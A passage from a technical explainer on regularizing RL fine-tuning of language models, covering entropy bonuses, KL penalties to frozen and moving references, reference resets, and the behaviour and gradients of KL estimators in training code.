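The researchers who first tried an entropy bonus on reasoning models were disappointed. Cui and colleagues found that accuracy on some mathematics tasks hardly changed with the size of the bonus. In Shen's 2025 runs, the bonus produced small gains over GRPO, averaging 0.3 points across six mathematics tests for one model and 0.9 points for another. With a constant coefficient, entropy was steady at first but began to fluctuate sharply after about 175 steps, around when the scores stopped improving.

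A slightly larger coefficient can wreck the model. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with two coefficients. At 0.001, the bonus barely affected the fall in entropy, and average accuracy rose from 44.2% to 44.5%. At 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40, and the model gave nearly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary and wrote meaningless text. Such an abrupt change would be expected if the push on nonsense tokens grows with their probability. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that one uncertain token makes the tokens after it more uncertain.

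Longer responses make the problem worse. In *TRE* (2026), Huang, Lu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under different limits on response length. On competition mathematics, small bonuses helped at a limit of 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried hurt at 4,096 tokens and above. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points at a limit of 32 tokens and by 64.1 points, from a baseline of 64.12%, at 512 tokens. Their explanation is that if each token has a probability ε of being invalid, a response of T tokens contains no invalid tokens with probability (1 − ε)^T. At ε = 0.001, that probability is 95% for 50 tokens and 2% for 4,000.

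Huang and colleagues then compared a plain bonus of 0.001 with PPO on three tasks and two model sizes. The bonus did worse in four of the six comparisons, though by less than a point on the accuracy tests. On the task that used a learned reward model, as in RLHF, the bonus lowered the average score for both models.

*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that improbable tokens cause the harm. It reports that in a model with a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, fewer than five have a probability above one in a million at a typical step. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model in three ways and tested it on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. Accuracy was 57.92% with no bonus, 53.23% with a bonus over the whole vocabulary, and 58.13% with the same bonus over only the likelier tokens. Leaving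 out the unlikely tokens removed the damage, but the restricted bonus was not clearly better than no bonus. Even the drop of 4.7 points is uncertain, because one problem is worth 3.3 points and the researchers did not repeat the training runs.

Shen's theory supports the same conclusion but gives no useful estimate of the damage. It bounds the reward lost to an entropy bonus by α times the log of the ratio of possible to optimal responses. For Shen's setting of α = 0.002 and 3,072 tokens, with a vocabulary of 150,000 and one optimal response, the bound is about 73, while a correct answer earns 1. Yet that run scored slightly better than the one without a bonus. A simulated problem with 100,000 actions is more informative, because the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

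### What replaces the plain bonus

Huang and colleagues apply the bonus only among plausible tokens. One version takes the smallest set of tokens that together have 99% of the probability, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and rewards the entropy of the result. They call this set a trust region, though it limits which tokens get the bonus, not how far an update can move the policy. This version beat PPO in all six comparisons. On the task with a learned reward, the smaller model's average score rose from 3.24 to 3.88, close to the reward model's maximum of 4.0 on its training data. The same reward model scored responses in both training and evaluation, so the gain doesn't show that people would prefer the responses.

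Another approach, from Jiang and colleagues, penalizes the squared difference between the current entropy and a target, which is its value at the start of training. This penalizes entropy equally for being above or below the target. They also restrict the term to plausible tokens and to the most uncertain positions in each response. Average accuracy was 46.1% with the full method. Without the target it was 30.6%, because entropy still rose too far even at a coefficient of 0.0001. With the target alone it was 43.6%, slightly below training with no entropy term, although accuracy improved for majority votes over several answers.

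Shen instead adjusts the coefficient during training, raising it when entropy falls below a chosen range and lowering it when entropy rises above it. Shen's bonus also ignores the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary. In one test, training with a constant coefficient reached about the same accuracy, but entropy and response length grew out of control. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses an adaptive controller, and raises a practical objection to the plain bonus, that calculating entropy exactly requires holding the scores of every token in memory.

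The table compares four of these studies. The study in the last row uses Info-GRPO, a method from Hu and colleagues. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Study | Model | Test | No bonus | Plain bonus | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Average of six | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of five | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
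| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME24 | 57.9 | 53.2 | 62.1 |

Info-GRPO encourages variety between responses instead of between tokens. Half of the training prompts include a random number from 1 to 10. The objective rewards entropy on the ordinary prompts and penalizes it twice as strongly on the numbered ones. The model can then learn a different, confident way of solving the problem for each number. At test time it gets only the ordinary prompt. On average, Info-GRPO outperformed GRPO by about three to four points on three models, but by only 0.2 on a fourth. Rewarding and penalizing entropy equally made training unstable and lowered AIME24 accuracy to 52.5%.

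Instead of an entropy bonus, Cui and colleagues use KL-Cov, which penalizes KL divergence from the previous policy only on the tokens whose updates would reduce entropy most. In verl's results, it raised average accuracy from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Later comparisons are mixed. KL-Cov beat PPO in all of Huang and colleagues' tests, but when Hu and colleagues retrained the smaller model, it averaged 39.3%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

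*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that remedies for entropy collapse can cause an entropy explosion instead. More entropy also does not always help. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) cites work by Agarwal and colleagues that substantially improved a model's results in mathematics, physics and coding by training it to lower the entropy of its own outputs, with no correct answers supplied.

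## Combined objectives and moving references

RLHF programs often use more than one of these regularizers at once. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, penalized divergence from a frozen model and also used PPO, which clips each update. With exact updates, a stronger limit on each update does not compensate for a weaker penalty toward the prior, because only the fixed references affect where training ends. Several designs fall between a frozen reference and one that changes at every update, and the same algebra shows in which of them the pretrained model has a lasting influence.

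### A fixed prior and the previous policy in one update

Let β be the coefficient of the penalty toward the frozen model π_ref, and λ the coefficient of the penalty toward the previous policy π_old:

maximize E_π[r] − β KL(π||π_ref) − λ KL(π||π_old)

Written out for one prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) [ r(y) + β log π_ref(y) + λ log π_old(y) − (β+λ) log π(y) ]

As in the derivation of the tilted policy, this equals a constant minus (β+λ) times a KL divergence. The solution is

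π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+λ)) × π_old(y)^(λ/(β+λ)) × exp( r(y)/(β+λ) )

So the two penalties act like a single penalty of strength β+λ toward a blend of the pretrained model and the previous policy.

Training comes to rest when an update returns the policy it started from. Setting π_new and π_old both equal to π and collecting the powers of π gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

This is the tilted policy at β, which doesn't depend on λ. The resting points are also independent of λ for a neural network that can't represent the tilted policy. KL(π||π_old) has zero gradient when π equals π_old, so any resting point must also be a resting point of the fixed-prior objective alone.

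λ does determine the speed. Call the tilted policy π*. Taking logarithms of the update and subtracting log π* gives

log π_new(y) − log π*(y) = [λ/(λ+β)] × [log π_old(y) − log π*(y)] + constant

The constant is the same for every response, so it cancels when we compare two responses. Each update therefore multiplies the error in the log-odds between any two responses by λ/(λ+β). With β = 1 and λ = 1, the error halves at each update and falls below 1% of its initial size after seven updates. With β = 1 and λ = 9, this takes 44 updates. With β = 0, which is the case of repeated previous-policy updates, the factor is 1 and there is no tilted policy to approach.

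The starting point doesn't affect the final policy either. In the earlier example, five previous-policy updates with c = 1 raised the probability of the overrated answer D to 98.6%. If we then add a fixed-prior penalty with β = 1 and keep λ = 1, the next three exact updates lower D's probability to 54.7%, 12.2% and 4.2%, and it eventually converges to 1.3%.

Increasing λ reduces the effect of noise in the reward estimates as well as the step size. If the reward estimate changes from one update to the next, the combined update uses a weighted average of all the estimates so far, in which each one counts λ/(λ+β) times as much as the one after it. With β = 1 and λ = 9, independent errors in this average have a standard deviation about 4.4 times smaller than the errors in a single estimate. Vieillard and colleagues found a similar benefit for a previous-policy penalty, but there the average gives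 every past estimate equal weight. The combined update gives older estimates less weight, so the effect of an early mistake fades over time.

### Adding an entropy bonus

An entropy bonus of αH(π) changes the resting point, because the uniform distribution is another reference that never moves. The same steps give

π*(y) ∝ [ π_ref(y)^β exp(r(y)) ]^(1/(α+β))

and errors now shrink by λ/(λ+α+β) per update. In the four-response example:

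| Objective | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prior, β = 1 | 0.457 | 0.443 | 0.087 | 0.013 |
| Entropy bonus, α = 1 | 0.038 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.757 |
| Both, α = β = 1 | 0.386 | 0.380 | 0.168 | 0.065 |

Adding the bonus to the fixed-prior penalty raises D from 1.3% to 6.5%. The formula now divides the reward by 2 instead of 1, which halves its weight and lowers D. But the formula also takes the square root of every pretrained probability, which flattens the prior and by itself would raise D from 0.1% to 2.0%. The ratio between B and C, which have equal rewards, falls from its original 5.1 to the square root of that, 2.3.

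The flattening remains even when the reward is correct. If D's reward were corrected to 0, the policy would still produce D 1.5% of the time under the combined objective, compared with less than 0.1% under the fixed-prior penalty alone.

For a single-token choice, flattening the prior is the same as raising its temperature. Ziegler and colleagues lowered their prior's temperature to 0.7, and an entropy bonus with α = 0.43β would have cancelled that change. Adding an entropy bonus to a run with a carefully chosen prior therefore also changes the prior.

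### Trust-PCL

*Trust-PCL* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) maximizes reward plus τ times the entropy, subject to a limit ε on the KL divergence from a recent policy, without using a pretrained model. The limit becomes a penalty with coefficient λ. As above, this adds λ times the recent policy's log-probability to the reward and gives entropy a coefficient of τ + λ, but only τ affects the policy that training converges to. With one prompt and fixed rewards, exact updates converge to a policy proportional to exp(r/τ), or to the highest-reward responses if τ is zero.

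Trust-PCL trains by reducing the squared error in an equation that the optimal policy satisfies along any sequence of actions, whichever policy chose them. It can therefore reuse old data, which TRPO can't.

It also calculates λ instead of finding it by trial and error. Nachum and colleagues used a formula to estimate the divergence between the reference and its reward-tilted version from the returns of the last 100 episodes. They then searched for the λ at which this divergence matched the limit. In the four-response example, a limit of 0.142 would give λ = 1. The formula assumes that τ is zero and that the environment is deterministic, but they report that it worked well even though their experiments did not meet all of its assumptions.

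They write that the two regularizers "serve different purposes": entropy helps exploration, while relative entropy (another name for KL divergence) makes training more stable and allows a faster learning rate. Their experiments support the claim about relative entropy. On simulated robots, training became less stable as they loosened the KL limit, and they conclude that the method would fail without one. The entropy bonus had a marginal effect at best, and many of their best results used no bonus (τ = 0). They suggest that these tasks needed little exploration, so the experiments don't really test the claim about entropy.

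Trust-PCL matched or beat TRPO on all six tasks. Its best average reward was 7,057 on a simulated cheetah, compared with 4,344 for the paper's version of TRPO, and 6,104 on a four-legged robot, compared with 4,348. Trust-PCL also needed less experience, and much of that advantage came from reusing old data. A version that reused less data behaved much like TRPO.

### A KL budget around a frozen model

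A KL penalty lowers the objective as divergence grows, while a KL constraint sets a maximum divergence. TRPO made the constraint famous by limiting divergence from the previous policy, but a constraint can also limit divergence from a frozen model.

If we maximize reward subject to KL(π||π_ref) ≤ K, the solution is the tilted policy with the β that makes its divergence equal to K. This policy is optimal because any policy with more reward and no more divergence would also score higher on the penalized objective, which the tilted policy already maximizes. In the four-response example, K = 0.142 gives the policy for β = 1, and K = 0.867 gives the policy for β = 0.5. The limit stops mattering only when K reaches 6.908, the divergence of a policy that always produces D. Below that, the policy's divergence from the pretrained model stays within K however long we train.

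Ziegler and colleagues used a budget because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. After each update their controller calculates the relative error

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. β can therefore change by at most 2% per update, and needs about 35 updates to double. In one set of runs the target was 8 nats for a continuation of 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token.

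*PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power-converter circuits, uses a similar rule to control divergence from a frozen supervised model. It multiplies β by the exponential of a constant times the gap between the measured and target divergence, and keeps β between a minimum and a maximum. If β reaches the maximum, the divergence can still exceed the target, so the target is not a strict limit.

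The choice between a penalty and a budget matters most when the scale of the reward changes. In the four-response example at β = 1, doubling every reward raises D from 1.3% to 12.2%. With a budget of 0.142, the controller would double β and leave the policy unchanged. The same adjustment is a drawback when rewards shrink. If every reward were a tenth as large, perhaps because the responses hardly differed in quality, a fixed β of 1 would keep the policy close to the prior, at a divergence of 0.001, but the controller would cut β to 0.1 and use the whole budget on those small differences.

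Divergence from the previous policy can also be either penalized, as in PPO's penalty, or constrained, as in TRPO. So whether a method uses a penalty or a constraint does not determine which policy the divergence is measured from.

### References that move

The remaining cases change the reference during training, though not always at every update. One number is enough to compare them. If training starts from the pretrained policy π_0 and solves each problem exactly, the policy always has the form

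π(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(s r(y))

for some number s. In the earlier table of repeated updates with c = 1, s is simply the number of updates. If s settles at a finite value, the pretrained model keeps its influence. If s grows without bound, only the highest-reward responses survive, and the pretrained model affects only how the policy divides probability among them.

| Reference | s under exact updates | Policy after unlimited training |
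|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Stays at 1/β | Tilted policy at β |
| Frozen model, with λ toward the previous policy | Approaches 1/β | Tilted policy at β |
| Frozen model, with a KL budget | Settles where the divergence meets the budget | Tilted policy at that divergence |
| Copy of the policy, replaced at intervals | Grows by 1/β per interval | Highest-reward responses only |
| Moving average that keeps 99% of its old value | Grows by 1/β about every 100 updates | Highest-reward responses only |
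| Policy that generated the data, k updates old | Grows by 1/β every k + 1 updates | Highest-reward responses only |

### Resetting the reference every few hundred steps

A reset copies the current policy into the reference, which then stays fixed until the next reset. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long training runs the KL term can increasingly dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates. Its remedy is to periodically replace the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and restart the optimizer's internal state. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated) describes the same technique as ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) and says that standard training on verifiable rewards stalls after a few hundred steps because of accumulated divergence.

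Such a stall isn't necessarily a fault under the fixed-prior objective, because the policy may have reached the balance between reward and divergence that β sets. Resetting the reference returns the divergence to zero and lets the policy move further from the original reference, which makes sense if the reward is more trustworthy than the original β implied.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the settings for one such run, on a model with 32 billion parameters. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and the latest policy replaced the reference every 400 steps. Each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so each reference was used for 204,800 answers. If a correct answer earns 1 more than a wrong one, the tilted policy at β = 0.001 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1000). Even with the first reference, the optimal policy would therefore have been almost always correct, without any resets.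 In that run, the penalty and the resets probably mattered because they affected the path the policy took during training.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the path to the optimum matters. As with repeated previous-policy updates, the exact optimum after i intervals is the same as for a fixed reference with β/i. If only the optimum mattered, a weaker fixed penalty would therefore work as well as resetting the reference.

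They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a large reward model in place of human judges both to label the training comparisons and to score the results. The figures are the percentages of summaries that this judge preferred to a reference summary:

| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5 | 76.4 |
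| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5 | 82.0 |

No fixed β matched the resets on the smaller Pythia model. Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/i in the i-th interval, so that each interval had the same optimum as with resets. This did better than a constant β but worse than resetting. They argue that a reset keeps the policy near the good region it has just found, while a weaker penalty to the old reference lets it move anywhere. They also argue that long training after each reset moves the model to settings where the reward model is more accurate.

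On a set of everyday instructions, however, resets were slightly better than a fixed reference only for the smallest of three models (17.4% against 16.9%). They were slightly worse for the middle one (27.1% against 27.6%) and clearly worse for the largest (49.2% against 52.8%). Resets also needed many more gradient steps to work well.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a different reason the path could matter. They construct a problem with one prompt, where the pretrained model gives the best response at least one time in six, and run exact gradient ascent on the reward, with or without a KL penalty to the pretrained model. The average reward rises steadily, but the probability of the best response first falls to almost nothing. The gradient changes a response's score in proportion to how often the policy already produces it, so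 a common, fairly good response can take probability from a rarer, better one. Once the best response is that rare, the gradient barely raises its score, and the number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially as the required accuracy increases.

According to Huang and colleagues, a fixed penalty doesn't prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty lets the best response disappear along the way. With resets, the penalty can be strong in every interval because the gains accumulate. If the policy solves each interval's problem exactly, the gap to the maximum reward after t intervals is at most β/t times the log of the pretrained model's coverage (the average number of samples it needs to produce a best response). They prove that sufficiently accurate approximate solutions are enough. On most prompts, every policy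 along the way then produces a best response at least half as often as the pretrained model did.

So a method can preserve the pretrained model's ability to find good answers without permanently limiting how far the policy moves from that model. The full guarantee, including the number of gradient steps, applies only to policies that are linear in fixed features, which excludes fully trained neural networks. The constructed problem shows that a fixed reference can fail in this way, but it provides little evidence about how often that happens.

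### Following a moving average of the weights

Instead of jumping at intervals, the reference can follow the policy gradually. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, update the reference's weights by

θ_ref ← η θ_ref + (1 − η) θ

where θ stands for the policy's weights and η is slightly below 1. This is an exponential moving average (EMA), and the reference trails the policy by roughly 1/(1−η) updates. Trust-PCL used the same rule with a coefficient of 0.99, so its "previous" policy was about 100 training steps old.

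The average always contains some of the pretrained weights, but their share is about η^t after the average has been updated t times, which goes to zero. The combined update at the start of this section also uses a blend, but the pretrained model's share there is β/(β+λ) at every update. This constant share gives the combined update a resting point near the prior.

Zhang and Ba analyze how the gap between the policy and its reference develops when the reward gradient stays roughly constant. Let q be the learning rate times β times the curvature of the KL divergence in some direction of the weights. The gap stays stable if q is less than 1 + η. Their equations also imply that once the gap has settled, the policy keeps moving at a fraction

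(1 − η)/(1 − η + q)

of the speed it would have without the penalty. With η = 0.99 and q = 0.01, it moves at half speed. With a frozen reference η is 1, so the fraction is zero and the policy stops. A moving average therefore slows training most in the directions where the output probabilities are most sensitive to the weights, but never halts it while the gradient persists.

Zhang and Ba tested the method on a three-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 31.2% for GRPO with a frozen reference and 34.8% with the moving average. Accuracy rose to 42.3% with a second change, which calculates the divergence over the most likely tokens at each step instead of from one sampled token. This second change accounts for most of the paper's headline 35.6% relative gain over GRPO. In mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with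 both changes averaged 52.8% on six tests, compared with 50.3% for GRPO. They also found that removing the KL penalty led to collapse when they trained all the model's weights.

For the search task they recommend η = 0.99 with the average updated only every ten steps, so the reference trails the policy by about 1,000 steps. In theory the pretrained weights' share of the reference shrinks toward zero, but at the end of a 500-step run it would still be about 60%.

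### Anchoring at the policy that generated the data

Large training systems often generate responses and update the model at the same time, so the responses come from a checkpoint that is several updates old. "On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization", where Zhang introduces the method KLPO, uses that sampling policy μ as the reference. The solution to the penalized problem satisfies one equation for each response:

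β log[π(y)/μ(y)] = r(y) − c

where c is β times the log of the average of exp(r/β) under μ. KLPO trains the policy to satisfy this equation by least squares on the recorded responses. In the four-response example, with the pretrained policy as μ and β = 1, c is 0.427. The method would fit a log-ratio of −0.427 for A, 0.573 for B and C, and 2.573 for D, which together give the tilted policy.

The recorded probabilities appear inside a logarithm, so KLPO, unlike PPO, doesn't multiply each sample by the ratio of new to old probability and has no large ratios to clip. The term c is hard to compute because it depends on every possible response. Zhang replaces it with the average reward plus β KL(μ||π), and proves that this leaves the solution unchanged if the model can represent that solution. A token-by-token version needs only one response per prompt.

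The Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models were trained with a close variant of this loss that replaces c with the average reward (0.302 in the example). In their analysis of resets, Huang and colleagues show that this simplification adds a penalty on moving away from μ, so even a perfect fit may not produce the intended policy. They prove that a strong enough KL penalty keeps the resulting error small, and that repeated updates still approach the maximum reward under their assumptions.

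The reference can differ from the sampling policy. Bai and colleagues separate them because the reference determines the target of each round of training, while the sampling policy determines only which responses are available to learn from. They prove that, under idealized conditions, responses from any mixture of older policies lead to the same target, provided that each token's update also counts the KL penalties on later tokens. On eight mathematics benchmarks, their method was more accurate overall than GRPO in all seven comparisons that used older or reused responses, by up to 2.58 percentage points. With fresh responses and one update per batch, the two methods were about equally accurate. Neither method penalized divergence from the initial model.

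Under KLPO's rule, a delay in refreshing the sampling policy μ only slows the growth of s. If μ is always k updates old, s grows by 1/β every k + 1 exact updates. But if all the responses come from the pretrained model, μ never changes, and the same loss becomes a fixed-prior penalty whose optimum is the tilted policy at β.

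## Telling the terms apart in papers and training code

The same KL formula can be a fixed-prior penalty or a trust region, depending on which model the policy is compared with. Authors are inconsistent in the names and symbols that readers usually rely on to tell the two apart. Some papers and software manuals use "old policy" for the pretrained model, "reference policy" for the previous policy, and "trust region" for a limit around either.

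### Misleading names and symbols

The usual symbol for the previous policy is π_θold. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, use it for the pretrained model. They taught a model of 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to N digits, and then used reinforcement learning to extend it to N+1 or N+2 digits, with a penalty on

E_π[log π_θ − log π_θold]

Their π_θold never changes during reinforcement learning, so the term is a fixed-prior penalty, though anyone who knows PPO would take it for a limit on each update. Their results fit this reading. Success on longer sums depended on a few "critical tokens" where the model had to depart from its pretrained behavior. Under the standard penalty, the probability of getting these tokens right often fell back to its initial level. A penalty measured from the previous policy would not pull the model back to that level, because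 the reference would have changed during training.

The manual for TRL, Hugging Face's open library for training language models, has contained the opposite mistake. One version of its *GRPO Trainer* page describes the clip as keeping updates from deviating "excessively from the reference policy", but the formula beside that sentence divides by the probability under the old policy, π_θold. Some older logging notes hosted on Hugging Face describe the KL penalty as keeping the new policy close to the "old policy", then list a separate KL between the old and new policies. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.ppo* describes PPO as keeping the policy near its "original parameter configuration", which could be read as the weights before any training but in PPO means the weights before the current update.

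The name "trust region" is easier to defend. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the KL term a trust-region penalty and describes the frozen reference as "a language prior and a trust region". A trust region is the area around a policy where an approximation is accurate enough to rely on. In TRPO the approximation is the surrogate objective, which is accurate near the policy that generated the samples, so the region has to move with that policy. RLHF relies on a reward model, which is most accurate near the kind of responses it was trained on, so it makes sense to keep the center fixed. But most readers know the term from TRPO, and may conclude that the policy can move any distance from the reference as long as each step is small.

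Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, group together methods that stay near "an initial, reference, or behavior policy". This is enough to contrast them with methods that improve the reward, but a reader could mistakenly infer that PPO's clip limits the total drift. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Matching*, distinguish the terms. They penalize KL from a reference policy, treat maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as the case where the reference is uniform, and use "soft trust-region updates" only for a method that limits updates.

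### Which policy comes first

TRPO limits KL(π_old||π), while RLHF penalizes KL(π||π_ref), which puts the new policy first. Papers often call RLHF's order "reverse KL" and the opposite order "forward KL".

Reverse KL mainly punishes producing what the reference rarely would, as the yes-or-no example showed. Forward KL, as Lambert explains, is large when the new policy neglects something that the reference often produces. The four-response example shows how far apart they can be:

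| Change | KL(new‖starting) | KL(starting‖new) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy, with 0.1 moved from A to the overrated answer D | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Pretrained policy, with B cut from 0.25 to 0.0001 and the rest given to A | 0.289 | 1.742 |
| The small update from the first example (D from 0.05 to 0.06) | 0.00195 | 0.00190 |

RLHF's order penalizes the new bad answer more than the loss of B, while TRPO's order penalizes the loss of B far more. If B disappeared completely, the KL divergence would be 0.290 in RLHF's order and infinite in TRPO's. The RLHF penalty is therefore good at discouraging strange new responses but much weaker at preserving ordinary ones.

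The order hardly matters for the small update. When probabilities change slightly, both divergences are close to half the sum of (change)²/(old probability), which is 0.002 here. The difference between them shrinks with the cube of the change, faster than the divergences themselves. But a policy at the end of RLHF may be far from the pretrained model, and then the order matters a lot.

Both conventions use samples that are already available, because a KL divergence is an average over the distribution written first. In TRPO, the samples come from the old policy. In RLHF, they come from the policy being trained, so estimating forward KL directly would require separate samples from the frozen model.

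Forward KL can still be worth measuring, even though RLHF penalizes the reverse, KL(trained||initial). Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which a model's forgetting of earlier tasks closely tracked KL(initial||trained), measured on prompts from the new task, with an R² of 0.96.

### Three estimators

An exact KL divergence needs a sum over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from sampled ones. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discusses the estimators now known as k1, k2 and k3. For a response y sampled from the policy, let δ = π_ref(y)/π(y). Then

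k1 = −log δ

k2 = ½ (log δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

Here are their values for the updated policy from the first example, measured against the pretrained model:

| Response | Policy | Pretrained | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 0.70 | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.049 | 1.183 | 0.700 | 0.490 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.001 | 4.094 | 8.382 | 3.111 |
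| Average under the policy | | | 0.525 | 0.853 | 0.525 |

The true divergence is 0.525. k1 equals this on average, but it is negative for A, and an estimate from a few samples can be negative too. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) addresses k1's high variance with a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces part of the random sampling with an exact average. k3 adds δ − 1 to k1. This term averages zero under the policy, so k3 is also correct on average. k3 is never negative, and in this example its standard deviation is 0.68, compared with 1.20 for k1. k2 is too high here, but for the small update in the previous table it gives 0.00200 against a true value of 0.00195.

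k3 has this property only if the samples come from the policy it is measuring. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* page warns that on other tokens it estimates neither KL divergence. If the samples above had come from the previous policy (0.30, 0.50, 0.15, 0.05), k3 would have averaged 0.501.

### The right value with the wrong gradient

Training code can subtract β times the estimate from the reward and treat the estimate as a constant, as Ziegler and colleagues did with k1, or it can add β times the estimate to the loss and differentiate it. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an estimator's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it works in either the reward or the loss.

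The clearest failure is using k1 as a loss. Changing the policy changes the average of k1 by changing both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response appears. Differentiating k1 on a fixed batch captures only the change in the log-ratios. The term log π_ref doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so it drops out, and what remains lowers the log-probability of every sampled response with equal weight. These effects cancel on average because the probabilities must add up to 1, so the penalty adds only noise. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, and its training curves were nearly indistinguishable from those of a run with no penalty.

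The next table shows how strongly each choice lowers the probability of a sampled response. A negative number means the choice raises it. Each column's average has been subtracted, because equal pushes on all responses cancel out.

| Response | Correct KL gradient | k1 as loss | k2 as loss | k3 as loss | k3 in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.441 | 0 | −1.441 | −1.500 | 0.059 |
| B | 0.168 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.500 | −0.332 |
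| C | 0.658 | 0 | 0.658 | 0.694 | −0.035 |
| D | 3.569 | 0 | 3.569 | 0.983 | 2.586 |

k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. So does k2 as a loss, even though its value is wrong, because the derivative of ½(log δ)² contains the log-ratio itself. Do and colleagues prove a matching result, that minimizing the squared log-ratio on fresh samples is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence.

k3 as a loss gets the direction right for every response, but the strength wrong. Its push is 1 − δ, which can never exceed 1, however overrepresented a response becomes. D is sixty times as likely as under the pretrained model, and k3 pushes it down about a quarter as hard as it should. For a response that has become much rarer than under the pretrained model, 1 − δ has the opposite problem and can become enormous. Liu and colleagues describe k3 as a biased, first-order approximation, accurate only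 near δ = 1.

A little algebra shows what k3 as a loss penalizes instead. Averaged over fresh samples, its gradient is

E_π[(1 − δ) ∇log π] = −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y)

which is the gradient of KL(π_ref||π). The program reports an estimate of reverse KL while its updates follow forward KL. This changes the optimum, which becomes

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y))

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, the four-response example gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.233, 0.125, 0.024 and 0.617. The tilted policy at the same β gives D only 0.013, and k3 would need a β of about 2.8 to hold it there. (This assumes one-token responses, exact gradients and rewards that the program doesn't rescale.)

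k3 in the reward is worse in this example. A has become too rare and B too common, yet it pushes A down and B up. Because k3 is positive whether a response has become more or less likely, the optimizer cannot tell which way to correct it.

Liu and colleagues also compared k2 and k3 as losses in training. Both restrained the policy, but k2 kept it closer to the reference, with steadier rewards and slightly higher entropy. The experiment used β = 0.5, which is 500 times the coefficient in the DeepSeek-R1 run described earlier, so it gives little evidence of how large the difference would be in runs with weak penalties.

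The equivalence between k1 in the reward and k2 as a loss treats the whole response as one action. Many programs instead compute the loss token by token. This loss doesn't penalize an early token for leading to later text that has low probability under the reference model, whereas a penalty in the reward can. The same difference exists between an entropy bonus added to the loss and one included in the return.

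### GRPO contains both comparisons

For each sampled token, GRPO maximizes

min(wA, clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε)A) − β(δ − 1 − log δ)

where w = π/π_old and δ = π_ref/π. For D in the updated policy, w is 0.06/0.05 = 1.2 and k3 is 3.11. With an advantage of 1 and β = 0.04, the token contributes 1.2 − 0.124 = 1.076.

If the optimizer takes several steps on one batch, the samples no longer come from the current policy, so the k3 term must be multiplied by the same ratio w that corrects the reward term. Liu and colleagues report that implementations commonly leave this ratio out. A penalty inside the reward is corrected automatically, because PPO multiplies the whole advantage by w.

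Training code can also turn off the clip or the KL term. In TRL, `num_iterations` sets how many times the optimizer uses each batch. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explains that at the default of 1, the clipped objective reduces to the plain one. It also notes that leaving out GRPO's KL term has become common practice. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*, which covers another training library, lists a default KL coefficient β of 0, so the program doesn't load a reference model. It also lists one pass per batch and a clip range of 0.2. With those defaults and fresh samples, neither the clip nor the KL term has any effect, even though the configuration file may show a clip range.

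### How to identify a term

Four questions are usually enough.

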